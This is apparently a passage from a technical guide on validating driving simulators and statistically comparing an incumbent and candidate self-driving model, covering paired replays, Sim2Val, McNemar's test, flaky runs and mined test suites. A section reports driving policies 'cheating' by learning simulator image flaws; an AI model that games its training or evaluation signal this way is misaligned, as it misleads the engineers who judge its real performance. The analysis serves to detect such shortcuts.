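*PrimeSim* (2026) shows how a simulator can misjudge good models in particular. It compared eight policies in two world models, with a conventional simulator standing in for reality. One world model ranked all eight correctly. The other followed the general trend, with a correlation of 0.91, but underrated the three best policies. Their success rates in the conventional simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%, but this world model put them at about 67%, 69% and 67%, with the best policy marginally last of the three.

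For driving, the most direct claim comes from the carmaker Xiaomi. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of the company's driving model ranked the same in its world model as in real-vehicle tests. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because higher simulator scores went with fewer such events. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own result and is reported without confidence intervals. With six models, the usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.24 to 0.99 for the first correlation and 0.09 to 0.98 for the second, ignoring the sign.

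The mean maximum rank violation, a common measure of ranking errors, can be misleadingly small when failures are rare. As *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, the measure takes the largest real difference in score between each model and any model that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all models. If a simulator swaps two robot policies that succeed 80% and 60% of the time, the violation is 0.20. The two example driving models get through an hour without a failure about 99.9% and 99.99% of the time. A simulator that swaps them gets the one comparison the team cares about wrong, but its violation is only 0.0009, which looks almost perfect.

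### Running the same software on the road and in the simulator

In a paired test, the model, not a human, must drive the real car. The team records the camera images, the vehicle signals, every command and the exact software version. It then rebuilds the scene, starts the simulated car from the same position and speed, and lets the same version drive. Playing back the other road users as recorded is fair here, because a good simulator should keep the car close to where it really was.

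The team can then compare three things:

- The path, meaning the distance between the real and simulated positions at each moment, split into sideways and lengthwise parts.
- The margins, such as the closest distance to another vehicle and the largest deviation from the lane centre.
- The verdict, meaning whether each run passed or failed.

Each replay should run several times, because some simulators give different results from identical starts. If the simulated paths differ from each other by 20 centimetres, a 20-centimetre difference from the path driven on the road is not evidence of a reality gap.

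"The same software" includes the code that turns the model's plan into commands. *Lao Siji* measured how much this code matters in AlpaSim. When the project passed the plan of openpilot's shipped model straight to the simulator's controller, the model scored 0.245 out of 1 on 433 scenes. With the project's own speed-control layer in between, the same weights scored 0.377. The direct route also produced a false alarm with the project's own adapted model. The simulator's controller follows positions and has no penalty on steering, so when a plan required more braking than the brakes could give, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 scenes.

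Even 0.377 is surprisingly low for a model that keeps its lane on ordinary roads every day. The shipped model often stalled in reconstructed scenes, and the benchmark penalises slow driving. The benchmark also requires the model to follow a route, but the model cannot turn at junctions. The score therefore reflects both the reality gap and a task the model was never built for. To separate the two, the team would have to replay roads that openpilot had driven and use openpilot's own control code in the replay.

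When a replay disagrees with the road, the team can swap simulated parts for real ones until the disagreement disappears. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four such arrangements using a small-scale vehicle and its digital copy: software alone, a physical vehicle linked to a simulation, mixed reality, and fully real tests. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, uses mixed reality at full size. *The ultimate driving test for AI*, by Waabi's founder Urtasun (2025), describes a real lorry driving round a test track while an onboard computer inserts simulated vehicles and pedestrians into its camera and lidar data. The tyres, brakes and delays are real, so if the disagreement persists, the inserted images or the simulated traffic are the likelier cause.

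### Waabi's realism score

Waabi also publishes a figure for its ordinary simulator. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Urtasun describes a method much like the one above. Waabi makes a digital copy of a real scene, runs the same software release in it and measures the difference between the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The company claims a score of 99.7% from what it calls extensive paired tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. Five examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All five show a lorry handling ordinary lane changes, merging traffic or an exit.

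The formula doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a score of 99.7% over a 500-metre run means an average error of 1.5 metres. An error of that size would rarely matter along the road, but sideways it would put a lorry over the line. A single average can't distinguish the two, and it doesn't measure whether the simulator reproduces failures or ranks two models in the same order as the road does.

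The case for pairing is still sound. Urtasun argues against the simpler method of comparing totals, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard in the simulator and on the road. The totals can match even when the causes differ. The simulated vehicle might brake for pedestrians who aren't there, and the real one for scraps of tyre on the motorway. An engineer who worked from the simulated failures would then fix the wrong fault.

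### Comparing verdicts

When failures are rare, the overall share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of a simulator. If 10 of 1,000 paired scenes end in failure on the road, a simulator that never shows a failure still matches the road result in 99% of the scenes. The team instead needs to know what share of real failures the simulator reproduces, because a low share means false confidence, and what share of simulated failures also happen on the road, because a low share means false alarms.

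Few real failures are available for checking the simulator. Even if it reproduces ten out of ten, it could still miss up to 26% of failures, at 95% confidence. The team should therefore replay all of the incumbent model's past interventions, using the software version that was driving at the time.

The team's failure rule relies on the simulator to decide whether a takeover was needed, so the same replay can't also be evidence that the simulator is right. To validate the simulator, a person should judge from the video whether the takeover was necessary, without seeing the simulated result. The team can compare the real and simulated paths only up to the takeover, because nobody knows where the car would have gone without it.

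### Correcting road averages with Sim2Val

Paired runs can also make a small amount of road driving more informative. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a control variate, a standard statistical method for reducing the noise in an average by using a second, related quantity.

Suppose the team wants a model's average closest distance to another vehicle at junctions. It has driven n junctions for real, with results F₁ to Fₙ, and replayed each one, with simulated results G₁ to Gₙ. It has also simulated k further junctions without driving them, with results G′₁ to G′ₖ. The estimate is

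μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where β sets how strongly the simulator counts. If the real junctions average 10.0 metres, their replays 10.5 and the further simulations 9.6, then by the simulator's account the team happened to drive easier junctions than usual. With β = 0.8, the estimate drops to 10.0 − 0.8 × (10.5 − 9.6), or about 9.3 metres.

The simulator can be badly biased without distorting the result. If it adds two metres to every distance, both G averages rise by two metres and the error cancels. The simulator only has to predict which junctions will have larger distances than others.

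For a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)) + (1/k) × β² Var(G)

The best β makes this as small as possible, and it is (k/(k + n)) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Putting it back into the formula gives

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − (k/(k + n)) × ρ²) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With ρ = 0, the simulator contributes nothing and the team has the ordinary average of n real runs. With ρ = 1, the team has the precision of n + k real runs.

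Luo and colleagues tested this with a real self-driving system and a neural reconstruction simulator, using 138 paired junction episodes and 781 further simulated ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the variance of the average fell by 82.9%, from 1.0374 to 0.1776. The margin of error, which depends on the square root of the variance, shrank by 59%. Matching that precision without a simulator would have taken 807 real episodes. A perfect simulator would have given the precision of 919 real episodes, the sum of 138 and 781.

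For deviation from the lane centre at junctions, the reduction was 81.7%. On curved roads, with 75 paired episodes and 423 further ones, the reductions were 69.5% for closest distance and 74.3% for lane deviation. (The paper gives the correlation for the first junction result as 0.995, but its formula and its variances imply about 0.988.)

In a test of how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded velocity, by contrast, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07. With 200 paired runs and 400 simulated ones, the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the paired runs to train a small function to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the runs used for training could no longer count towards the average.

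The method also works with an open-loop score in place of a simulator. On the nuPlan driving dataset, Luo and colleagues used open-loop results, which take less compute, to improve estimates of closed-loop ones. For one measure in scenes near long vehicles, 350 paired runs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone.

Two conditions matter for a small team. First, the real and simulated scenes must be random samples of the same kind of driving, so the team can't drive only the interesting junctions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which applies a closely related method to robots, picks the scenes for real trials uniformly at random. Second, the pairs must come from the model under test. A correction measured on the incumbent may not hold for the candidate, so every candidate needs its own real driving. Driving 138 junctions at ten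 an hour would take about 14 hours.

### Why rare failures gain less

Luo and colleagues measured distances, which give a useful number on every run. A yes-or-no failure gives a zero almost every time. When failures are rare, the squared correlation between real and simulated verdicts is roughly

ρ² ≈ (share of real failures reproduced) × (share of simulated failures that are real)

ρ² is the product of the two shares from the comparison of verdicts, which are the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of simulated failures that are real. If both are half, ρ² is 0.25. Even unlimited simulation would then reduce the variance by only a quarter, so a team that needed 3,000 real hours would still need 2,250. If the simulator reproduces 80% of real failures but reports five times as many failures as occur on the road, only 16% of its reported failures are real, and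 ρ² is 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.13.

The larger obstacle is that a few hundred hours may contain no failures. In 300 hours, the worse of the two example models has a 74% chance of having none. Every F is then zero, so the measured covariance and β are also zero, and the formula estimates a failure rate of zero with zero variance. The data still support only the 3/T bound, which at 300 hours excludes rates above one failure per 100 hours.

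Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers average performance, and they leave measures of extreme outcomes for later work. A team comparing two models would use it mainly to check whether the candidate keeps larger margins than the incumbent on the road. Estimating a failure rate from rare simulated failures is a separate problem that depends on how the team searched for those failures.

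### Models that learn the simulator's flaws

All of this assumes that the model responds to the road in the images. A model trained in a simulator may instead respond to flaws in the images, which comma.ai calls cheating.

The company had this problem with its early simulator, which warped recorded images to show the car off its path. The model was trained to return to the path the human had driven. Images on that path were undistorted, and they warped more the further the car moved to one side, so the amount and direction of the warping showed how to steer back. A network can learn this cue much more easily than it can learn where people drive. On the road, the images are never warped, so a model that relies on the cue always drives as if it were on the right path and never corrects a drift.

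comma.ai's remedy was to hide the flaws from the part of the model that steers. It trained the vision network on undistorted video, with a penalty on the amount of information in its output, then froze it and trained only the steering part in the simulator. Goff and colleagues still use a bottleneck of this kind, limited to about 700 bits. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the only other option was to keep improving the hand-coded simulator, and every attempt to improve the driving model risked more cheating.

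A candidate model that exploits flaws in the simulator would hold its lane perfectly in that simulator and beat an incumbent that doesn't exploit them, but it would soon drift out of its lane on a real road.

comma.ai changed its answer when it moved to a world model. *openpilot 0.11* argues that more data and computing make a learned simulator more faithful, and that a policy smaller than the simulator "won't cheat". The world model has two billion parameters, and the policy that trains in it is a small transformer. The reasoning appears to be that a small network can't memorise the quirks of a much larger one, so it is easier for the policy to learn to drive.

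That seems too strong. The warping trick worked because it was simple, and a small network can learn a simple cue however large the simulator is. At least two features of comma.ai's world model could provide such a cue. It undershoots commanded movements, and the later images it receives in training might leave traces of where the human went. Neither is known to cause cheating. But the evidence in the release is that image quality improves with more data and parameters, and that drivers make more use of the mode in which the driving model controls speed. Drivers' preferences count in the driving model's favour, though they don't isolate cheating.

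A good test, run by somebody other than comma.ai, would train policies of several sizes in the same world model, including some as large as the world model or larger if resources allow. Each policy would drive in the world model, in a simulator built another way, and on the road. If the claim is right, performance outside the world model should drop no more for the smaller policies than for a model that hasn't learned to exploit the world model's flaws. A larger drop should appear only as a policy approaches the world model's size.

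A quicker test, which takes an afternoon, can catch the original form of cheating, where a model uses the warping in simulated images to detect that it is off its line. On a closed track, the driver steers the car half a metre off its line, lets go and records whether the model steers it back. The camera images are real and contain no warping, so a model that relies on warping will carry on straight.

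### Testing in the simulator that trained the model

Even without a deliberate shortcut, a simulator is likely to make the models trained in it look better than they are. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, explains that a policy trained in a world model optimises against that model's predictions and so finds errors that ordinary validation misses. It recommends checking whether a policy can exploit them. The risk is greatest when the incumbent and the candidate trained in different simulators, as happened between openpilot 0.10 and 0.11, because whichever of the two simulators the team uses, one of the models will have trained in it.

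*Lao Siji* reports a lead on one benchmark that did not hold on two others. Its adapted openpilot model scored 0.133 higher on 433 AlpaSim scenes than a model from the competition's organisers, with a 95% interval of 0.095 to 0.172. Both models had trained in AlpaSim, but the project had also used those scenes to choose its training recipe and driving rules. On HUGSIM, another benchmark with reconstructed scenes, the adapted model scored 0.460 and the organisers' model 0.457, too close to separate. On a third benchmark, Odyssey, the adapted model scored lower, at 49.4 against 55.2, although the organisers' model received target points from the recorded route there.

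The paper attributes the adapted model's lead in AlpaSim to a rule that limits speed behind other vehicles. Without its speed-control layer, the adapted model matched the other model in AlpaSim too, so there is no sign that its lead came from exploiting bad images. Its improvement over the shipped openpilot model also carried over to HUGSIM, where the score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, so some of what it learned in AlpaSim was useful outside that simulator.

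Goff and colleagues' MetaDrive tests avoided this problem, but they were too easy to show which of the two good networks was better. To compare models of similar quality, the team needs harder scenes in a simulator where neither model has trained.

### Agreement on easy scenes

A simulator can match the road for hundreds of hours just because nothing difficult happens. On an empty motorway, a good model stays in its lane in almost any simulator. The scenes used to compare the two therefore have to include some where a small change turns a pass into a failure.

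Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on this in *WorldFailBench*, using robots that handle objects. They looked for pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy succeeded much less often in one scene than in the other, for example because a basket stood slightly further away. Then they ran the same pairs in the world models. In one set of simulated two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. Policies also failed for different reasons in the world models, where the frequencies of planning errors and execution errors were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the world model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at showing the stage at which each policy failed.

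The equivalent in driving would be a cut-in that the driving model handles with a 12-metre gap but not with an 8-metre one. A world model that fails to capture this difference might show a safe outcome at both distances. Its results would still match those on the road almost every time in ordinary traffic, where most gaps are larger. The team can test for this on a track, using a soft dummy vehicle that cuts in at progressively smaller gaps, and check whether the simulated margin shrinks as fast as the real one.

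### Spending 300 hours

With 300 road hours for validation, a team might divide them like this:

| Driving | Hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate offsets, braking and staged cut-ins on a track | 40 | Check steering delay, recovery and behaviour near failure |
| Random routes, alternating between the two models | 120 | Measure how well simulated margins predict real ones |
| Routes with many roadworks and heavy traffic | 80 | Check the situations where failures are likeliest |
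| Reserve | 60 | Check later candidates and new simulator versions |

Track tests come first. If the simulated car responds to steering faster than the real one, or a model doesn't recover from a nudge, the team should fix the problem before any further driving. At one manoeuvre every five minutes, 40 hours of testing allow 480 manoeuvres, or 240 per model.

On the random routes, both models should drive the same roads at similar times of day, so that neither gets easier traffic. At two cut-ins an hour, each model encounters about 120 in its 60 hours. If real and simulated margins correlate at 0.9 and the team simulates 2,000 further cut-ins, the combined data give about as much precision as 510 real cut-ins, or 255 hours of driving. Comparing the real and simulated margins also shows whether the simulator favours one model. If its error in the margin varies by 40 centimetres from scene to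 scene, the team can measure the difference in average error between the two models to within about 10 centimetres.

Random driving will produce only about 12 work zones and one emergency vehicle per model, which is why the plan includes 80 hours on chosen routes. Those runs should stay out of the averages for ordinary driving. Emergency vehicles will be scarce on any route, so the team has to rely on staged scenes and past interventions for those cases.

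The team should write down what counts as agreement before the first drive, and judge each kind of situation separately. A simulator may be good enough for cut-ins but useless for roadworks at night. The team can then use it for cut-ins, but has to leave night roadworks out of the simulated comparison and test them on the road.

The reserve matters because the validation has to be repeated whenever the simulator or the candidate model changes. A new simulator version needs only new replays of the old drives, which take computing time, but a new candidate needs new driving. Thirty hours of driving yield about 60 cut-ins. If the correlation across those is 0.9, its 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 0.94, which is precise enough to detect when a simulator that worked for the last model does not work for the new one.

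## Comparing two models on the same segments

Once the team knows which situations its simulator reproduces well, it can run the incumbent and the candidate on the same segments and compare the verdicts segment by segment. Segments easy enough for both models to pass, or hard enough for both to fail, don't help decide which model is better. If each model ran on its own sample instead, one might get more hard segments by chance, and it would take thousands of extra segments to average out the difference.

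### McNemar's test

Suppose both models run on 2,000 segments, with these results:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 1,936 | 4 | 1,940 |
| Incumbent fails | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 1,958 | 42 | 2,000 |

The candidate fails 18 fewer segments. The team can use Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to judge whether chance could explain this difference. The test uses only the 26 discordant segments, those on which exactly one model fails. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that fails on a discordant segment. The calculation is the same as for failures on the road, except that it excludes the 38 segments that both models fail.

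Write b and c for the two discordant counts, here 22 and 4. The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would give a result at least this lopsided:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summing over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i segments out of b + c, and the factor of two counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. Of the 67.1 million possible outcomes for 26 coin tosses, 17,902 have four heads or fewer. Doubling that share gives p = 0.0005, which is strong evidence that the candidate is better on this suite.

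If the team treats the 3.0% and 2.1% failure rates as coming from separate samples, the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most people would call inconclusive. The difference of 18 failures has a standard error of about ten in that test, compared with about five in the paired test. Separate samples would need about 7,700 segments per model to match the paired test's precision. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to the difference-of-proportions test in 1998.

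The other 1,974 segments do affect the size of the improvement, which here is 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.4. If the same 26 discordant segments had come from a suite of 200,000, the p-value would be the same, but the improvement would be a hundredth as large.

Pairing helps most when the models share many failures. On the suite of 16,800 segments, the worse of the two example models should fail nine times and the better one about once, so they can share only about one failure. If the worse model fails wherever the better one does, pairing raises the chance of a significant result (at the one-sided 5% level) from just under 80% to 90%.

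Pairing can also save human work. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) bases its check for model updates on the cases where the old and new models disagree, so people have less to label. A driving team can do something similar when a person has to judge whether a harsh stop was justified. If both models brake at the same place with the same force, they will get the same verdict, so nobody needs to watch the video to compare them.

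The exact test is conservative, which matters when there are few discordant segments. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test over 9,595 combinations of sample size and failure probability with no real difference to find. At a nominal 5%, the exact test gave a false positive 2.0% of the time on average. The mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed result from the two-sided p-value, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their medical examples, with seven discordant cases against one, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

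Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test, because it misses too many real differences. It is just as slow to detect a worse candidate as a better one, so it is not a safer choice for a car. They also advise against a common approximation with a "continuity correction". *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses that approximation for 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact test for fewer. On the 26 segments here, the approximation would give a p-value of 0.0009. Every version of the test leads to the same conclusion in this example, but a split of seven against one is borderline, so the team should choose its version before it sees the results.

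### Simulators that change their verdict

All of this assumes that each verdict is fixed, but a simulator may pass a model on one run and fail it on the next. Programmers call such a test flaky. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeatedly ran one driving model on the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. The verdict changed between runs on 43.6% of the routes. Collisions with other vehicles were among the verdicts most affected. In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but those scenarios were simpler and used a different driving agent.

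Flaky segments don't favour either model, but they can hide a real difference. Suppose that, on 100 of the segments both models passed, each model actually fails half the time at random. About 50 of them will become discordant, 25 in each direction. The score of 22 to 4 becomes 47 to 29, and the p-value rises from 0.0005 to about 0.05. The list of new failures also grows from 4 to 29, so an engineer who works through it will mostly be studying random failures.

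Discarding flaky segments from a comparison removes those where a model only just passes or only just fails, which is where a slightly better model will show its advantage. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky, which is reasonable when building a training set. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the result more when they agree. That helps with choosing which failures to investigate first, but deleting every segment on which the simulators disagree would also remove close cases.

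It is better to run each model several times on every segment and replace the single verdicts with the share of runs failed. Five runs per segment cut the random variance by a factor of five and, in the example, bring the p-value back down to about 0.003. To save computing time, the team can rerun only the segments that at least one model failed the first time, provided that it reruns both models on them. Rerunning only the candidate on the segments it failed would make the comparison unfair.

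Five runs of one segment don't count as five segments. A simple way to respect this is a permutation test:

1. For each segment, the program subtracts the candidate's share of failed runs from the incumbent's.
2. It adds up these differences over the suite.
3. It repeats the sum thousands of times, each time swapping the two models' labels at random on about half the segments.
4. The p-value is the share of these random sums that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

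With one run per segment, this gives the same answer as McNemar's exact test, apart from a small error from the random swapping.

### Shared random seeds

Some of the randomness in a simulator is deliberate. The vehicle model may add random gusts of wind, simulated drivers may yield at random, and many world models start each image from random noise. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. If the team gives both models the same seed on the same segment, they face the same gusts and the same traffic. *When One Step Is Enough* compares robot policies this way, using the same starting conditions and seeded noise for each.

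Suppose that each of 100 segments has a 30% chance of a strong gust at the worst moment, and that either model fails with the gust and passes without it. If the models run with different seeds, only one of them will get the gust on about 42 segments, and their disagreement on those segments is meaningless. Sharing seeds removes these disagreements, because both models then pass or both fail. The team should still use several seeds per segment, because one gust shows little about how a model copes with wind in general.

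Two runs that start from the same seed can stop drawing the same random numbers partway through. If the candidate brakes early and a simulated car turns off as a result, the program may make one fewer random draw, and every later gust of wind will then differ between the two runs. To prevent this, the simulator can use separate random sequences for the wind, the traffic and the image generator, and tie each draw to a time step instead of taking the next number in the sequence.

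Fixing seeds also leaves unintended randomness in place. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between tests with the same initial conditions and events. Osikowicz and colleagues explain that game engines run many calculations in parallel and can't guarantee the order in which they finish. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds physics calculations and image rendering as possible causes. A team can measure this variation by running the incumbent twice with identical seeds. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and the number of segments with different results is a baseline for judging how many new failures the candidate has.

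### Variants of one recording, and unequal weights

A simulator can easily turn one recorded cut-in into 50 by changing the gap and the speed. The variants help show where a model starts to fail, but each model's results across them are closely related. If the incumbent brakes too late for the white van in the original recording, it will probably do so in most of the 50.

Suppose that 15 of the 22 segments failed only by the incumbent are variants of one recording. The permutation test can allow for this by treating the 15 as a cluster and swapping their labels together. A single swap then moves 15 segments, so the random sums often reach 18 or more. The p-value rises from 0.0005 to 0.27 because most of the apparent evidence came from one event. For the same reason, a team with discordant results in only five clusters can't reach the two-sided 5% level, however many variants it makes, because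 five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time.

The test so far also counts every segment equally, although some kinds of situation occur far more often on the road. Suppose the 2,000 segments are 1,000 cut-ins, which happen twice an hour, and 1,000 emergency vehicles, which appear 0.02 times an hour. Each failure at a cut-in then adds 0.002 failures per hour to the estimated rate, and each failure at an emergency vehicle adds a hundredth of that. Here is one way the discordant segments could divide:

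| Situation | Failed only by the incumbent | Failed only by the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2 | 4 |
| Emergency vehicle | 20 | 0 |
| Estimated failures per hour | 0.0044 | 0.0080 |

The candidate wins by 22 segments to 4, but by this estimate it would fail more often on the road. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on six cut-ins, and a four-to-two split could easily happen by chance. The team has found that the candidate handles emergency vehicles better, but the team needs more cut-ins to tell which model would fail more often on the road.

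In the permutation test, the program can multiply each segment's difference by its exposure weight before adding the differences up. The weighted test has less power, since a few heavily weighted segments can dominate the sum, but it tests the quantity the team cares about. The unweighted counts for each situation are worth reporting alongside it.

### Stopping before the suite is finished

A team that watches the results come in will be tempted to stop as soon as the difference looks significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed number of cases no longer controls false positives if people can use the results to decide when to stop. If a team tests two equally good models after each fifth of the suite, at the 5% level each time, it will find at least one significant difference about 14% of the time, by the usual normal approximation.

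Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP for comparing robot policies. Users choose a significance level and a maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, a program goes through every score the two policies could have after each trial and marks those lopsided enough to stop the test. It marks as many as it can while limiting the chance that two equally good policies will have reached a marked score by a given trial. This limit starts near zero and rises evenly to the chosen significance level, such as 5%, at the last trial.

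In a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each, or 23 if the team had set a maximum of 500. Policies with closer success rates took more trials to compare. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, STEP could not decide between them, and Snyder and colleagues calculate that the team would have had to plan for about 500 trials to get a decision.

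The simulated task most like rare driving failures was stacking cubes, in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, while two earlier sequential methods needed 329 and 417. However, STEP tracks only each policy's total successes, not the trials on which the policies differ. If two driving models share most of their failures, STEP loses much of the benefit of pairing.

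ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies a standard sequential method that does use the disagreements. The paper concerns language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions, but the test needs only pass-or-fail results from an incumbent and a candidate. It works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake E = 1, and after each discordant segment it updates

E ← E × (1 + λ) if only the incumbent failed, or E × (1 − λ) if only the candidate failed

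where λ is the fraction of the stake it bets each time. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore declare the candidate better as soon as E reaches 20, whenever that happens, with at most a 5% chance of error.

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5, so each win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it. With 22 wins and 4 losses, the stake ends at about 468. If the discordant segments come in random order, it will typically pass 20 after about 13 of them, halfway through the suite. But being able to stop at any time weakens the test when failures are rare, because passing 20 takes eight wins even with no losses. For the two example models on the 16,800 segments, assuming as before that the worse model shares all the better one's failures, the better model gets at least eight wins 55% of the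 time, while a single test at the end detects the difference 90% of the time. With λ = 0.9, five straight wins are enough, but one loss cuts the stake to a tenth. The team has to choose λ before it starts.

Both methods need the segments in random order. If the cut-ins come first and the test stops early, the result covers only cut-ins. Both methods also assume independent trials, so variants of one recording have to count as one case.

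Early stopping is rarely worth the trouble in simulated replay. A fast world model can run the whole suite in about half a day, and the complete results are useful for much more than choosing the better model. Early stopping makes more sense on a test track, where every trial takes a driver's time.

### Suites built from the incumbent's failures

Past failures are an obvious source of difficult segments, and most of those on record come from the incumbent. Suppose a team collects 100 segments on which the incumbent failed, and that either model would fail each of them 30% of the time if it were run again. The candidate runs on all 100 and fails about 30. It appears to have cut failures by 70%, although the two models are equally good.

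The segments are in the suite because the incumbent failed on them by chance, whereas the candidate's results played no part in the selection. McNemar's test does not correct for this. It would count 70 segments that only the incumbent failed and none that only the candidate failed, which gives a p-value with 20 zeros after the decimal point. Adding more segments of the same kind would make the result look even more certain.

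To correct for this, the team first reruns the incumbent on the same 100 segments with new seeds and ignores the failures that put them in the suite. The incumbent will now fail about 30 of them too, and the improvement disappears. Interventions on the road also happened with the incumbent driving, so both models have to drive those scenes in the simulator before the team can compare them.

Rerunning the incumbent isn't enough to make the comparison fair when failures are repeatable. Suppose each model always fails on its own set of 100 segments in a large pool of recordings, and the two sets don't overlap, so the models are equally good. If the team builds the suite only from the incumbent's failures, the incumbent fails all 100 segments even on a fresh run, and the candidate fails none. To avoid this, the team has to search the same pool with both models and keep every segment that either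 one failed. The suite then has 200 segments, and each model fails half of them.

Some bias can remain even after this. Suppose the incumbent always fails on ten segments, while the candidate has a 1% chance of failing on each of 1,000 others. Both will fail about ten times in a pass through the pool, so the mined suite contains about ten segments from each. When both models run the suite again, the incumbent fails its ten segments and the candidate almost never fails. To rank the models, the team should use results from the whole pool or from a random sample of each kind of situation. The mined suite is better for learning why each model fails.

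Selecting the segments that the incumbent passed causes the opposite error. If two equally good models each fail 1% of the time at random, a suite of 10,000 segments that the incumbent passed will produce about 100 apparent regressions in the candidate. The incumbent would fail about as many if it ran again.

### New failures behind a better total

In the first example, the candidate fixed 22 segments and broke 4, which are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* measures them by the negative flip rate, their share of all cases, which is 0.2% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) instead uses their share of the new model's errors, because a model with few errors can't have many negative flips. By that measure, the update introduced 4 of the candidate's 42 failures, or about 10%.

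Negative flips are common even in routine updates. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers a classifier retrained from the same starting point on the old data plus some new data, which is how many teams make their next driving model. Performance improves, but the negative flip rate is high. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that when a model's margins are small, slight shifts in the boundary between classes can flip correct predictions. This evidence comes from classifiers but probably applies to driving too, so segments that the incumbent barely passed, for example with five centimetres to spare, are a good place to look for the candidate's new failures.

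The four new failures deserve separate review. They may be worse than the failures they replace, since a collision and a wheel over the line each count as one failure in the table. They may share a cause that the suite barely covers, such as a type of roundabout that appears in only five segments. Drivers who supervise a driver-assistance system also learn where it needs watching, and a new failure is likely to occur where they have stopped expecting one.

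The team can first check whether the flips are real by running both models 20 times on each of the four segments, with shared seeds. If the candidate fails all 20 runs of a segment and the incumbent fails none, the update has broken something. If both fail about six times, the segment is flaky, and only the candidate failed the first time by chance. For real flips, someone should watch the videos and then search the recordings for similar scenes to see whether the fault is confined to one odd junction.

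The team should do the same for segments that both models fail. McNemar's test doesn't use these segments, so it wouldn't show that the candidate hit a parked car where the incumbent only clipped a lane line. Repeating the comparison with only collisions counted as failures would show this, if there are enough collisions to compare.

### Testing many candidates on one suite

Teams rarely train just one candidate. Suppose a team tests 20 that are all as good as the incumbent, and calls a candidate a winner if it beats the incumbent at the one-sided 5% significance level. On average, about one will win by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false winner would be 64%. In practice, all 20 are compared with the same incumbent on the same segments, so if the incumbent did unusually badly by chance, several candidates may win together.

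Accepting any candidate that fails fewer segments is far worse, because a candidate that is only as good as the current model will fail fewer nearly half the time. ZayxShawn tested this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions, with only 40 problems to check each revision. When no real improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting test accepted almost none. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, on a deliberately simple task, but the size of the effect is consistent with the arithmetic.

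The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 candidates, the threshold for each would be 0.25% instead of 5%. A candidate with no losses would then need at least nine wins instead of five. The candidate that won by 22 segments to 4 would still pass easily. Few teams know in advance how many candidates they will test, as this correction requires.

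The betting test doesn't solve the problem by itself, because its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Twenty equal candidates could still produce one false winner on average. The guarantee also doesn't account for engineers using what they learn from the suite to design the next candidate.

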